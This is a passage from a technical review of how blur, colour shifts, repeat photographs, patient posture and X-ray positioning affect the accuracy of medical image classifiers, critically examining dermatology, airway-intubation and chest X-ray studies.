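| Blue shift (red lowered by 74 on a scale of 0 to 255) | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
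| Red shift (red raised by 74) | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.74 |
| Brightness cut to 60% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Brightness raised to 140% | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Saturation raised to 175% | 0.91 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.81 |

Brightness mattered only at the extremes. A change of 20% in either direction lowered AUC by at most 0.02. Changes in saturation lowered AUC by no more than 0.01 on either task. Petrie and colleagues take the contrast between the effects of blur and saturation as a sign that the networks depended on fine features. They suggest that motion blur did less damage than general blur because it leaves detail intact in directions other than that of the motion.

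On the management task, the strongest blue shift lowered AUC from 0.99 to 0.84 for both networks, and specificity from about 0.96 to 0.67. Petrie and colleagues conclude that a blue shift does more harm than blur on this task. At full strength, that was true of Wide ResNet, whose AUC under blur was 0.87, but not of Inception, whose AUC was 0.78. The ranking also depends on how strong the researchers made each artefact, since there is no natural way to match 4.5 pixels of blur with 74 units of red.

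The team counted a loss in performance as serious if it exceeded the gap between expert and average dermatologists in an earlier study. A loss that large in effect took a classifier from expert to below average. Blur of 2.17 pixels was enough to cause such a loss in both networks on both tasks.

All of these losses occurred on images the researchers had already cropped by hand. They kept each crop roughly square, left a margin no wider than the lesion, and cut out rulers, ink and other objects where they could. One reason for cropping was that early versions of the networks had learned to use the coloured marking discs beside many benign moles as a shortcut. Another was that many lesions were so small in the frame that shrinking the whole picture would have erased their finer features. Automated cropping could hardly have produced better crops, and the networks still failed when the lesion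 itself was blurred or discoloured.

The experiment does not show how much of the loss of accuracy was unavoidable. Blur destroys information that no classifier can recover, but it also makes an image unlike the training images. Petrie and colleagues trained their networks on randomly cropped and flipped copies, but not on blurred or recoloured ones. A network trained on mildly blurred lesions might have kept more of its accuracy. The researchers describe their figures as preliminary because the training sets were fairly small, and they recommend the method more strongly than the numbers.

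### Repeat photographs and simple transformations

Young, Fernandez and colleagues (2021), in *Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness*, used both forms of the design to test classifiers that distinguished melanoma from benign moles. Each classifier averaged the outputs of five networks and matched or beat dermatologists on standard test sets. The most revealing images came from consecutive patients referred for remote diagnosis at a veterans' hospital in San Francisco, and nobody had removed the poor pictures.

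For 79 of the lesions, the hospital had several photographs from the same visit, which could differ in angle or magnification. The main classifier's decision threshold was a melanoma probability of 20.9%, which gave it about the same sensitivity as dermatologists deciding whether to biopsy. Its predictions were inconsistent across photographs of the same lesion for 24 of the 79 lesions (30%). With so few lesions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 20% to 40%, but even 20% is high for photographs that often looked nearly identical.

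The team then rotated single photographs, flipped them from left to right, or adjusted their brightness and contrast. In the same hospital set, the predicted class changed for 16 of 101 lesions (15.8%) under at least one transformation. Across all the test sets, such changes meant that between 6.5% and 22% of lesions were misclassified in either the original or a transformed copy.

The median change in probability was only 0.014, which would move a lesion from 0.200 to 0.214 and across the threshold, but would not change the result for one that scored 0.05 or 0.80. These errors therefore mainly affect borderline lesions, for which a second opinion would be most useful. The percentages of inconsistent lesions include any lesion with at least one copy that crossed the threshold, so they exceed the chance that a single new photograph would change the answer.

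The results surprised Young and colleagues because the training images had included rotated copies and copies with altered brightness and contrast. They suggest that training can cover only some of the infinitely many ways to transform an image. In the same year, *Robustness of convolutional neural networks in recognition of pigmented skin lesions* (2021) similarly found that changes people barely notice could affect skin classifiers, and that the remedies it tested reduced the effect without removing it.

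Cropping does little to correct these transformations. Software can rotate a crop to level a pair of eyes, but a round mole has no upright position to guide the rotation. Young and colleagues instead had the classifier score several transformed copies of each photograph and averaged the scores, which did not raise AUC. Averaging can reduce random variation in a borderline score, but the copies all share the original photograph's faults. Several real photographs of the lesion might do better, as the team suggests.

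In the same study, the classifier was right on 77.2% of the hospital's remote-diagnosis images, although its confidence had implied 90.7%. This gap arose when the classifier was moved to new patients and new, unaltered pictures, so it may reflect case-mix shift as well as acquisition shift. Young and colleagues had already adjusted the classifier's probabilities to match its accuracy on validation images, and they conclude that developers need to repeat that adjustment for each population.

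### Photographs of X-rays on a screen

Re-photographing an existing medical image isolates the camera's effect even more completely, because the patient doesn't need to be there. In *CheXternal*, Rajpurkar, Joshi and colleagues (2021) did this with 668 chest X-rays from 500 patients. A physician displayed each X-ray on an ordinary computer monitor and photographed it with a phone, with five seconds per image to imitate a busy hospital. Some photographs had slight tilts, screen glare or moiré, the rippled pattern that appears when a camera's pixel grid overlaps with a screen's.

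Eight classifiers from different development teams processed both the original files and the photographs. None received any further training. The study's main measure was the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines true positives (TP), true negatives (TN), false positives (FP) and false negatives (FN):

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) ÷ √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for random ones. For the posed photographs in the earlier ten-patient example, it is (3 × 5 − 1 × 1) ÷ √(4 × 4 × 6 × 6) = 0.58.

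All eight classifiers did worse on the photographs. Their average MCC fell by 0.036, from 0.570 to 0.534, and their average AUC fell by 0.016. The drops for the five conditions listed individually average about 0.028 for MCC and 0.008 for AUC, so the typical loss may be slightly smaller than the overall figures. MCC fell from 0.643 to 0.580 for an enlarged heart but did not fall for fluid in the lungs.

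Averaged over the conditions, three of the eight classifiers did significantly worse on the photographs than radiologists did on the original X-rays, which is a demanding comparison. The other five were not significantly different from the radiologists.

The patient and the original X-ray were the same in both sets, so the whole loss came from the screen, the phone and how the physician took the photograph. Rajpurkar and colleagues also ran the eight classifiers on X-rays from another institution, where average MCC was 0.578, about the same as on the original X-rays. Photographing a monitor with a phone therefore reduced measured performance more than changing hospitals did, although the second hospital's images were a selected sample and may have been easier for some conditions.

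The small loss offers only limited reassurance about emergency photographs, because a monitor is flat, evenly lit and still, and the physician was told to centre the lungs and hold the phone steady. Cropping to the edges of the displayed X-ray could correct some of the remaining tilt and framing errors, but it would not remove the glare and moiré.

### Repeat-image tests of commercial classifiers

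The networks in these experiments are now several generations old. In newer repeat-image tests, commercial skin classifiers were fairly stable under controlled conditions. Zimmermann, Winkler and colleagues, in *Robustness of a neural network approved for skin cancer diagnosis*, a conference poster from Heidelberg, tested a product approved for clinical use in Europe. They took 2,744 dermoscopic images of 385 lesions with one digital system, changing the zoom, rotating the camera in steps of 90 degrees, or repeating the shot.

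The predicted class changed in 7.5% of the repeat images. The malignancy score, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by 0.102 on average. The intraclass correlation was 0.872, so roughly 87% of the variation in scores came from differences between lesions and the rest from differences between images of the same lesion.

It is tempting to set the 7.5% beside the 30% that Young and colleagues found and conclude that the problem has shrunk by three-quarters. But the first figure is a rate per image and the second a rate per lesion. The Heidelberg team took about seven images of each lesion, or six repeats after the first. If each repeat had an independent 7.5% chance of changing class, the share of lesions with at least one change would be

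1 − 0.925⁶ ≈ 37%

The real share is probably lower because the changes would cluster on borderline lesions. Still, the two results could reflect similar instability, and the Heidelberg images varied much less than phone photographs do.

Other developers can run a comparable test on newer models with University Hospital Basel's *Repeated Dermoscopic Images of Melanocytic Lesions*, a public set of 585 images. It contains five consecutive shots of each of 116 moles (one mole appears twice). The hospital collected them to check the consistency of two commercial networks. Its doctors took a biopsy if they suspected melanoma or if a network gave two high scores in a row, a rule that guards against acting on one stray prediction.

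### Foundation models

A foundation model is a large model that developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks. Learning from far more varied images could help such models cope better with bad photographs, but the evidence so far suggests that this depends heavily on how developers adapt them.

*MoPET* (2026) adapted three general-purpose image encoders, CLIP, DINO and DINOv3, to medical images and then tested them on damaged ones. Each test image received either no damage or one randomly chosen type at a random strength. Median accuracy fell by about 8 percentage points. The damage lowered accuracy by 4.5 points when DINOv3 had been adapted by retraining the whole encoder, and by 29.9 points when the same pretrained encoder had been adapted with AdaptFormer, which trains only small added modules.

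LoRA, another low-compute method, leaves the original weights alone and trains a small correction to them. It was among the most robust options in *MoPET*, but Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MedFM-Robust*, found it the least robust of five methods for adapting models that outline organs and lesions. The score for overlap with the correct outline fell by 0.048 with LoRA and by 0.025 with full retraining. The two studies used different tasks and original models, so they give no simple rule about adaptation, and a developer would have to test the particular combination.

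In *Revisiting the Role of Foundation Models in Cell-Level Histopathological Image Analysis* (2026), strong blur substantially degraded every model that classified microscope images of cells. The foundation models were much more accurate on clean images than compact networks built for the task, but they were not clearly more resistant to blur.

Training a model to handle degraded images can work very well. *Look at What Matters* (2026) graded eye damage from diabetes on retinal images from three collections outside the training data. It measured agreement with the correct grade using weighted kappa, where 1 is perfect. A model with standard training scored 0.648 on clean images and lost 0.053 under blur, 0.059 at half resolution and 0.065 with added noise. A new model, trained partly to keep its results consistent when images were degraded, scored 0.704 and lost only 0.004, 0.003 and 0.036.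 Without that part of the training, it scored 0.690 on clean images but lost 0.081 under blur, more than the standard model. Accuracy on clean images was therefore a poor guide to robustness. The result also suggests that much of the harm from moderate blur comes from unfamiliarity, since the consistent model lost so little on the same blurred images.

Taking an ordinary clinical photograph with a phone is very different from using a retinal camera or microscope, and comparable tests on ordinary clinical photographs seem to be scarce. *FOSSIL* (2025) tested a classifier for mpox, a viral infection that causes a rash, under changes meant to imitate phone-based diagnosis. AUC stayed above 0.975 under JPEG compression, blur and changes in brightness and contrast. Accuracy was 95.2% with moderate compression but about 89.5% with blur, the worst of the conditions.

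The same network with ordinary training had lower accuracy under every change, although its AUC stayed high. This resembles the earlier trolley example, in which the ranking of patients was preserved but their scores shifted across the threshold. *FOSSIL* describes its results as clinically acceptable, but an error rate of roughly one in ten could be too high for a contagious disease.

*CAMEO* (2026) kept each lesion the same and replaced the surrounding skin with a synthetic background of a different tone. An ordinary classifier's attention map, which marks the pixels that contributed most to a prediction, drifted from the lesion onto the new background. Training on images with swapped backgrounds gave a score of 0.810 on such pictures, against 0.792 for training that altered the lesion's colour instead. The gain is small, but the drift matters for cropping because a sensible crop keeps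 a margin of skin, and a lamp or a phone's colour processing can change the tone of that margin as easily as the lesion's.

The model that finds the lesion may tolerate image damage better than the classifier does. Cui and colleagues' tests included outlining lesions in dermoscopic images. After full retraining, MedSAM had an average IoU of 0.953 on clean images and lost 0.020 under general damage such as blur, noise and compression. A box drawn round such an outline would usually still contain the lesion. SAM-Med2D, tuned with LoRA, lost 0.106, which could begin to affect the crop. If these results carry over to phone photographs, a cropping system might often find the lesion correctly but pass the classifier an image too degraded to diagnose.

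### Multimodal models

Multimodal models accept images and text, and can answer questions about an image. Cui and colleagues tested five of them on 500 medical questions, with the images damaged at five levels of severity. To make different kinds of damage comparable, they adjusted each one until the image's structural similarity to the original, scored from 0 to 1, fell within the range set for that level. The mildest level kept similarity at 0.90 or above, and the most severe reduced it to between 0.50 and 0.59.

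Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general-purpose model from Google, had the highest accuracy on clean images (67.0%) and the largest drop (36.1 percentage points). GPT-4o-mini from OpenAI scored 50.0% and lost about 6 points. MedGemma, which Google trained for medicine, lost 3.1 points. Blur and motion blur were the most harmful types of damage, each lowering accuracy by around 8 points.

The Gemini figure is hard to reconcile with the last one. Even if the other two models lost nothing, these three losses would average about 9 points across the five models, which is more than the loss from the worst types of damage. The 36-point drop could describe severe damage only. The small losses may partly reflect low accuracy on clean images, which leaves a model less to lose. Both companies have since replaced these general-purpose models with stronger ones, so the results are a poor guide to what a hospital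 could use now. The questions covered many kinds of medical image, with no separate result for skin photographs.

A multimodal model can also look robust in a blur test because it barely uses the picture. *ModaLens* (2026) swapped the image in questions about medical findings and checked whether the answer changed. In the cases with the strongest evidence that the new image changed the correct answer, models given no written report changed their answers 51% of the time. Supplying a report cut this by about 45 percentage points. This matters in emergency care, where a doctor would normally provide the patient's age, symptoms and history along with the picture.

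Recent studies of the strongest multimodal models have mostly not tested them on clinical photographs taken in non-standard conditions. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Multimodal Large Language Models* tested Gemini Pro 3 and Claude Opus 4.7 on 200 cases of blistering mouth disease. The photographs were taken with a macro lens and a ring flash, and two senior clinicians removed any with blur, glare or poor framing. The models also received each patient's history. This is a reasonable test of diagnostic knowledge, but it leaves out the images that would show whether poor photographs still degrade performance.

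*Evaluation of multimodal large language models for psoriasis diagnosis* also used standardised photographs, 303 of them from 160 patients. ChatGPT-5 identified 93.1% correctly and Gemini 2.5 Flash 61.5%. Some models were more consistent than others when repeating an assessment. A conventional classifier normally gives the same output for the same file, but a chat model may not. For a fair experiment, researchers therefore have to submit the unaltered photograph more than once. If a model changes its answer for 6% of identical photographs and 10% of blurred ones, blur accounts for only about 4 of those 10 percentage points.

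The newer results don't show that the weakness has gone. Targeted training can nearly remove the effect of a particular kind of blur, while scale and broad training help less reliably. It is unknown whether the latest multimodal models still have the weakness on ordinary clinical photographs.

### Where altered images differ from real ones

Software can make an image worse in ways that no camera would. The clearest example is *Explainable fine-grained feature enhancement framework for strawberry diagnostic decision making*, which took plant disease models trained on normal photographs and tested them on overexposed ones. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, was between 0.47 and 0.61 when the overexposure was synthetic and between 0.95 and 0.98 when real light had caused it. The synthetic test therefore made the models look far more fragile than they were in the field.

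The same work shows that a blur test can be too easy. When the network was trained and tested on strawberry images so blurred that people could no longer see the disease, balanced accuracy on one dataset fell only from 0.972 to 0.939. Colour layout alone separated most of the classes. A clinical classifier that relied on the colour of a hospital's sheets could similarly stay accurate under heavy blur, and a developer might mistake the shortcut for robustness.

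Real blur in a photograph of a face is also less uniform than the blur in these experiments. If the camera focuses on the tip of the nose, the nose is sharp and the ears are blurred. Adding speckle to a finished file is unrealistic because the speckle skips the phone's denoising. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that they did not know how closely their blur settings matched real phone pictures.

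Most of the experiments also tested one fault at a time, whereas faults in an emergency department tend to occur together. In a dim room, a phone may hold its shutter open longer, which adds motion blur, and amplify the signal, which adds noise. A patient who scores 0.60 on a good photograph might score 0.53 in dim light and 0.54 with motion blur, both above a threshold of 0.5. If the two effects add up, the score with both faults is 0.47 and the prediction changes. The combined effect could also be larger or smaller than the sum, so researchers have to measure combinations directly.

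The frequency of each fault matters as well. Petrie and colleagues compare this to calculating risk, which multiplies the harm from an event by its probability. Severe blur that lowers accuracy by 30 percentage points but affects 2% of photographs would reduce overall accuracy by 0.6 points, whereas a colour cast that lowers accuracy by 5 points but affects 40% would reduce overall accuracy by 2 points. A hospital cannot tell which of these to fix first from a table of artefacts at fixed strengths.

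Repeat photographs avoid most of the problems with synthetic damage because a real camera made every image, but they cover a narrow range of conditions. In the San Francisco and Heidelberg studies, staff took the repeats of a lesion in one setting, so the building, lighting and photographer varied little. Rotating a picture in software or turning the camera over a mole changes only the image's angle within its own plane, so neither reproduces a half-hidden face, an oxygen mask over the mouth, or the way the cheeks settle towards the ears when a patient lies down.

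## Studies of patients imaged in different positions

Researchers have to image people in more than one position to measure how position affects a classifier. Anaesthetists have done this with photographs of the face and neck, which they use to predict who will be hard to intubate. Radiologists have compared chest X-rays of upright patients with those of patients lying on their backs.

### Informative poses and unfamiliar poses

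Suppose developers photograph the same patients sitting and lying down, train one model on each pose, and test both models on both poses. A(i, j) is the AUC of the model trained on pose i and tested on pose j. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on sitting | Tested on lying |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Lying | 0.62 | 0.86 |

A(lying, lying) is 0.86, which indicates how much useful information a lying photograph contains. A(sitting, lying) is 0.65, which is what a hospital would get if it took a model from the clinic and used it on trolleys. The clinic model's loss of 0.15 has two parts:

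A(sit, sit) − A(sit, lie) = [A(sit, sit) − A(lie, lie)] + [A(lie, lie) − A(sit, lie)]

0.15 = −0.06 + 0.21

The −0.06 is the difference in information between the poses, and it is negative because the photographs of patients lying down are more informative here. The 0.21 is the AUC lost because the classifier was not trained on such photographs, and training on them could remove this loss. An existing classifier can therefore do badly on the pose that is best for prediction. The split is approximate because AUC also depends on how many images the developers had for each pose.

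### Sixteen poses and sixteen models

To intubate a patient, a doctor passes a breathing tube through the mouth into the windpipe, usually with the patient lying down. The doctor holds the tongue aside with a laryngoscope, a lit metal blade, to see the vocal cords. The Cormack–Lehane grade describes how much the doctor can see. At grade I, the whole opening between the cords is visible, and at grade II, only part of it is. At grade III, the doctor can see only the epiglottis, the flap above the cords. At grade IV, the epiglottis isn't visible either.

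In *Creation of an artificial intelligence model for intubation difficulty classification*, Hayasaka, Kawano and colleagues (2021) tried to predict grades III and IV from photographs. They analysed 202 of 205 eligible surgical patients at a Japanese university hospital, 54 of whom had a difficult view. They photographed each patient the day after surgery in sixteen poses, eight sitting and eight lying. The poses combined a front or side view, an open or closed mouth, and a neck that was neutral or bent back.

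The team trained a separate network for each pose, starting from a network already trained on 14 million images. It divided the patients into training and test sets in five ways and took the median AUC. It counted a model as good enough if the AUC was above 0.7 and the lower end of its 95% confidence interval was above 0.5. Three of the sixteen models met that standard, and all three used photographs taken from the side with the patient lying down.

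| Pose (lying, from the side) | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mouth closed, neck neutral | 0.864 | 0.731–0.969 |
| Mouth open, neck neutral | 0.758 | 0.594–0.921 |
| Mouth closed, neck bent back | 0.727 | 0.568–0.886 |

The worst of the sixteen models had an AUC of 0.387, and none of the models that used images of seated patients could separate easy from difficult patients. The best model had a sensitivity of 81.8% and a specificity of 83.3%. The bedside tests that anaesthetists normally use had AUCs between 0.558 and 0.673 in the same patients.

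A side view shows the length of the jaw and the distance from chin to larynx, both of which affect how easily a laryngoscope gives a clear view. Heat maps for patients the best model classed as easy were concentrated on that area. Lying down also puts the neck roughly where it will be during the procedure, and Hayasaka and colleagues cite earlier work in which anaesthetists judged difficulty better with the patient lying than sitting. Another possible explanation is that the lying photographs were more alike because a bed supports the head.

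The ranking of the poses is much less secure than the table suggests. A typical test set contained 11 difficult and 30 easy patients. For a model that had learned nothing, the standard error of the AUC on such a set is

√[ (11 + 30 + 1) ÷ (12 × 11 × 30) ] ≈ 0.10

A model with no predictive ability would therefore score an AUC anywhere from about 0.30 to 0.70 on a single test set. The median of five sets varies less, but testing sixteen poses gives sixteen chances of a lucky result. Hayasaka and colleagues chose the training settings with the best AUC for each pose and don't describe using separate images to make that choice, so all sixteen figures are probably too high. The AUC of 0.864 is hard to explain by luck, but the other two passes could be lucky. With so few patients, the failure of the seated models does not prove that seated photographs lack the necessary information.

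The team tested each model on the pose it was trained on, so all sixteen results are of the A(i, i) kind. They do not show how a model trained on seated patients would perform on patients lying down. The team could test the 240 missing combinations of training and test pose with the same photographs, although a model that already fails on its own pose can lose little more accuracy on another.

### Training on a mixture of views

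Emergency staff cannot require patients to hold one pose, so a model trained on several might suit them better. Koca, Kutlusoy and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Difficult Tracheal Intubation Using Multi-Angle Photographic Analysis with Convolutional Neural Networks*, photographed 109 patients with an iPhone 7. They took sixteen pictures of each patient, half sitting and half lying down, and trained a single network on both positions to classify intubations as easy, medium or difficult. The best version had an accuracy of 88.6%.

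Koca and colleagues do not break the 88.6% average down by pose, so it could come from about 95% on seated pictures and 82% on lying ones, or the reverse. More seriously, they treated the 1,744 pictures as independent samples and do not state that they kept each patient's pictures together when dividing them into training and test sets. If they had assigned 70% of the pictures to training at random, the chance that none of a test patient's other fifteen pictures landed there would be 0.3¹⁵, or about 1 in 70 million. Nearly every test picture would then show a patient whose other pictures the network had been trained on, with the correct label, so it could score well by recognising the patient without learning anything about airways.

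Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Improving difficult direct laryngoscopy prediction using deep learning and minimal image analysis*, avoided this by keeping all of a patient's pictures in the same part of the data. Their South Korean study was much larger, with 18,163 smartphone pictures of 3,053 patients. They wanted four views of each patient: front, front with the neck extended, side, and mouth open. A researcher took the pictures at the bedside, with patients sitting up where possible, but did not move those who were lying down or propped half upright. The team also deliberately let the distance, light and background vary, which makes these photographs the closest to emergency conditions in this group of studies.

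To balance the classes, Kim and colleagues trained and tested on 6,616 of the pictures, half of them from patients with a difficult view. They compared a network that learned only to predict difficulty with one that also learned to name the view. The training penalty for the second network was

L = 0.9 × L(difficulty) + 0.1 × L(view)

where each L on the right is a cross-entropy loss. The network therefore learned to work out the view from the picture, and staff would not have to enter it. A third version had the experience of the person doing the intubation as its extra task. The table gives the AUC on each of four test sets.

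| Version | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 | Set 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty only | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| With view | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| With practitioner's experience | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.84 |

The published range of 0.81 to 0.88 covers all three versions. Learning the view raised the average by 0.02, and more than half of that gain came from the third test set. The improvement is small but plausible, since a short distance from chin to neck means something different in a side view than in a front view.

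It also has little to do with posture. The four labels describe the camera's direction, the mouth and the neck, and none indicates whether the patient was sitting or lying down. Kim and colleagues report no separate result for the patients they photographed lying down, so it is unknown whether the varied training made the model more robust to posture.

Results from other large collections are a little lower. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence Using Images and Clinical Assessment* describes an earlier system by Cuendet and colleagues that had an AUC of 0.81. It was built from the faces of 900 patients with the mouth open, the tongue out, the gaze raised or the head turned. Xia and colleagues used seven photographs of each of 5,849 patients and reached an AUC of 0.779.

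### The patients these studies left out

Emergency intubation is riskier than intubation before a planned operation. *Artificial intelligence for early identification* (2026), a letter on rural anaesthesia, gives a major complication rate of 28% in emergency settings. It suggests AI airway assessment as a subject for research but does not recommend that hospitals adopt it. That caution seems right, because the studies exclude many of the patients an emergency doctor would most want help with.

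The most recent example is *Predicting difficult laryngoscopy via three-dimensional graphical modeling and hybrid artificial intelligence* (Uslu Bayhan, Kervancı and colleagues, 2026). The table lists its exclusion criteria alongside those of the study of 109 patients, both quoted from the papers.

| Patients excluded | Koca and colleagues | Uslu Bayhan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | "underwent emergency surgeries" | "Cases requiring emergency surgical intervention" |
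| Facial injury or abnormality | "maxillofacial trauma"; "head and neck tumors"; "congenital malformations" | "significant maxillofacial trauma, tumors, or severe anatomical deformities" |
| Neck problems | "cervical joint restriction"; "cervical vertebra trauma"; "laryngeal injury" | "cervical spine instability or clinically significant restriction of cervical movement" |
| Other | "neurological deficits" | "facial hair or facial accessories interfering with airway assessment" |

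Both studies also excluded children and pregnant women. The earlier studies had similar gaps. Hayasaka and colleagues excluded patients who could not follow instructions and those whose first intubation used anything other than a standard laryngoscope, which probably removed some of the hardest airways. Kim and colleagues excluded unconscious patients, those with full stomachs, and anyone intubated outside the operating room. They included people having neck surgery and 107 having emergency operations, but these were only 3.5% of the total, and the paper does not report their results separately.

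A stiff or injured neck can make intubation difficult, so a model developed without such patients has had little chance to learn one of the main signs of difficulty. Half of the sixteen poses also require the patient to bend the neck back, which staff would not allow after a suspected spinal injury. Many trauma patients are already in the best pose from the Japanese study, lying with the neck neutral and the mouth closed, but a rigid collar would cover much of the area between chin and larynx where the heat maps were concentrated.

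Even cooperative patients can be hard to photograph from the side. Uslu Bayhan and colleagues seated 198 elective patients upright, at a fixed distance and under standard light. Software then located landmarks on the face and neck and calculated distances, angles and ratios from them. It could measure how far the mouth opened in 193 patients, but the length of the jaw in profile in only 22. The team attributes the missing jaw measurements to positioning and posture. For the other 176 patients, the model received the same median value for jaw length.

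Leaving out the profile measurements lowered the AUC from 0.808 to 0.787 and sensitivity from 85.7% to 71.4%. The test set contained only seven patients with a difficult view, so the drop in sensitivity comes from a single patient. The model also used fifteen clinical details, including neck circumference, so its AUC does not reflect the photographs alone. The landmark failures are probably more useful to anyone planning automated cropping, because many cropping systems depend on this kind of software, and here it mostly failed on side views of people who were sitting still.

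Three-dimensional scans avoid some of the problems with angles because software can rotate the finished model of the head. In *Pre-operative three-dimensional face scans for predicting difficult facemask ventilation*, Wünsch, Bommes and colleagues (2026) scanned 398 patients to predict who would be hard to ventilate through a mask. Ten features of facial shape gave an AUC of 0.74, about the same as the 0.73 from an existing clinical score. Each scan took up to a minute, and every patient sat upright in the same room. The team excluded 96 people because their anaesthetists planned a rapid sequence induction, a quick method commonly used in emergencies when the stomach may be full.

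No published study appears to have taken a photograph-based airway model developed on elective patients and tested it on emergency patients. *Artificial Intelligence for Predicting Difficult Airways* (2025), a review, concludes that developers have tested most models only under controlled conditions. In August 2026, Uslu Bayhan and colleagues were still asking for studies in emergency departments and intensive care. Yamanaka and colleagues developed models on emergency patients in *Machine Learning Approaches for Predicting Difficult Airway and First-Pass Success*, but used clinical data rather than photographs.

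Part of the reason may be practical. According to the review *Artificial Intelligence in Anaesthesiology*, the extra steps needed for standardised photographs are often unworkable even in a busy clinic before planned surgery. But testing a model on emergency patients would not require them. Staff could photograph each patient once as they lay, run the finished model on the picture later, and compare the prediction with the recorded grade.

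### Chest X-rays taken upright and lying down

Chest X-rays are a useful comparison because their framing barely changes with the patient's position. The lungs fill most of the image whether the patient stands or lies down, so there is little for cropping to correct. Position instead changes the anatomy and the direction of the beam.

When a patient is upright, loose fluid around the lung sinks to the bottom of the chest and forms a dense area with a clear upper edge. When the patient lies down, the fluid spreads behind the lung and produces a faint haze. Air that has leaked around the lung also moves to the front of the chest, where its edge is harder to see. The abdominal organs also push the diaphragm up in this position, so the lungs look smaller and denser.

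The beam matters because an X-ray picture is a shadow. If D is the distance from the X-ray source to the detector and d the distance from the heart to the detector, the heart's shadow is larger than the heart by a factor of

D ÷ (D − d)

For an upright chest X-ray, the patient usually faces the detector, so the heart is close to it. If the source is 180 cm from the detector and the heart is 8 cm from it, the heart is magnified by a factor of 1.05. A patient in bed usually lies with the detector under the back and the source nearer. If those distances are 100 cm and 16 cm, the factor is 1.19, so the same heart looks about 14% wider than in the upright image. Resizing the image does not correct this, just as it does not correct the distortion in a close-up photograph of a face.

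Rudolph, Schachtner and colleagues (2022), in *Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation*, tested CheXNet on X-rays of patients who were upright and patients who were lying down. CheXNet is a widely used, already trained network that scores each of several findings separately. The upright images were 563 X-rays from an emergency unit in Munich. The X-rays taken lying down came from 166 patients, most of them critically ill, who also had a CT scan within 90 minutes. The table gives the AUCs for CheXNet and for radiology staff.

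| Score | Upright | Lying | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXNet "infiltration" | 0.737 | 0.825 | +0.088 |
| CheXNet "pneumonia" | 0.876 | 0.801 | −0.075 |
| CheXNet "consolidation" | 0.873 | 0.673 | −0.200 |
| CheXNet "effusion" | 0.897 | 0.762 | −0.135 |
| Radiology staff, pneumonia | 0.939 | 0.782 | −0.157 |
| Radiology staff, effusion | 0.965 | 0.710 | −0.255 |

Rudolph and colleagues single out infiltration, a loose term for hazy areas in the lung, as the output that depended most on position. They write in the abstract that performance on infiltration was best on upright images and worst on those taken lying down, but their results and discussion show the opposite. From upright to lying images, performance fell more for both consolidation (fluid or pus filling the air spaces) and effusion (fluid around the lung) than it rose for infiltration. These were the only two changes for which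 the confidence intervals did not overlap.

The two groups differed in more than position. The patients who were lying down were much sicker, and their images were labeled using CT scans, which reveal disease that an X-ray can miss. Senior radiologists labeled the upright images by looking at the X-rays themselves. The radiology staff in the table also did much worse on the images of patients lying down, and their AUCs fell by more than CheXNet's. Different staff read the two sets of images, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of CheXNet's loss came from harder cases and a stricter reference standard.

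That explanation does not cover the reversal among the first three rows. Rudolph and colleagues scored CheXNet's infiltration, pneumonia and consolidation outputs against the same target, signs of pneumonia, in the same patients. Harder images should have lowered all three scores, but infiltration went from the worst of the three to the best, and consolidation went from almost the best to the worst. The team suggests this happened because the infiltration label in CheXNet's training data often occurred together with effusions and collapsed lung tissue. A hospital that chose the consolidation output based on results from upright patients would have chosen the least accurate of the three for patients in bed.

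Comparing positions is misleading for pneumothorax, air that has leaked around the lung, because CheXNet had largely learned to detect the tube used to drain the air. Its AUC was 0.719 on the upright images and between 0.722 and 0.818, depending on how much air had leaked, on a separate set of 6,258 images of patients lying down. None of the upright images contained a tube, but 73% of the lying patients with a pneumothorax already had one, compared with 13% of those without a pneumothorax. When Rudolph and colleagues compared untreated pneumothoraces with healthy lungs that had a tube beside them, the AUC fell to between 0.483 and 0.593, close to guessing. If a patient is lying down and has a tube, cropping the image to the lungs would usually leave the tube in the picture.

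## Tests on photographs from emergency departments and routine clinics

Experiments with altered photographs and fixed poses show what can make a classifier fail, but little about how often it would fail in ordinary use. External validation on photographs that staff took during normal care gives a better estimate, because poor light, odd angles and blur occur together in these photographs, and about as often as in practice.

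The drawback is that acquisition shift and case-mix shift arrive together, and doctors at the new site may also assign diagnoses differently. That last difference matters because developers score a classifier against a recorded label, which can be wrong. With y for the true diagnosis and ỹ for the recorded label, the earlier formula gains a fourth factor:

p(x, ỹ) = Σ p(z, y) · p(c | z) · p(x | z, c) · p(ỹ | x, z, y)

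where the sum is over patients, capture conditions and true diagnoses. An external test can change every factor except the third.

Labels alone can produce a sizeable drop. Suppose a classifier gives the correct answer to a yes-or-no question for 90% of patients at both hospitals. If 2% of the labels are wrong at the first hospital, and these errors are unrelated to the classifier's, its measured accuracy there is

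0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.02 ≈ 0.88

If 10% of the labels are wrong at the second hospital, it is

0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82

The differences can also cancel out. If worse photographs lower a classifier's score by 6 percentage points and easier cases raise it by 5, the measured drop is only 1 point.

### Hospital cues in chest X-rays

An early radiology study showed that internal tests can overstate how well a model performs on images from other hospitals. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUC was 0.931 on new images from those systems and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana.

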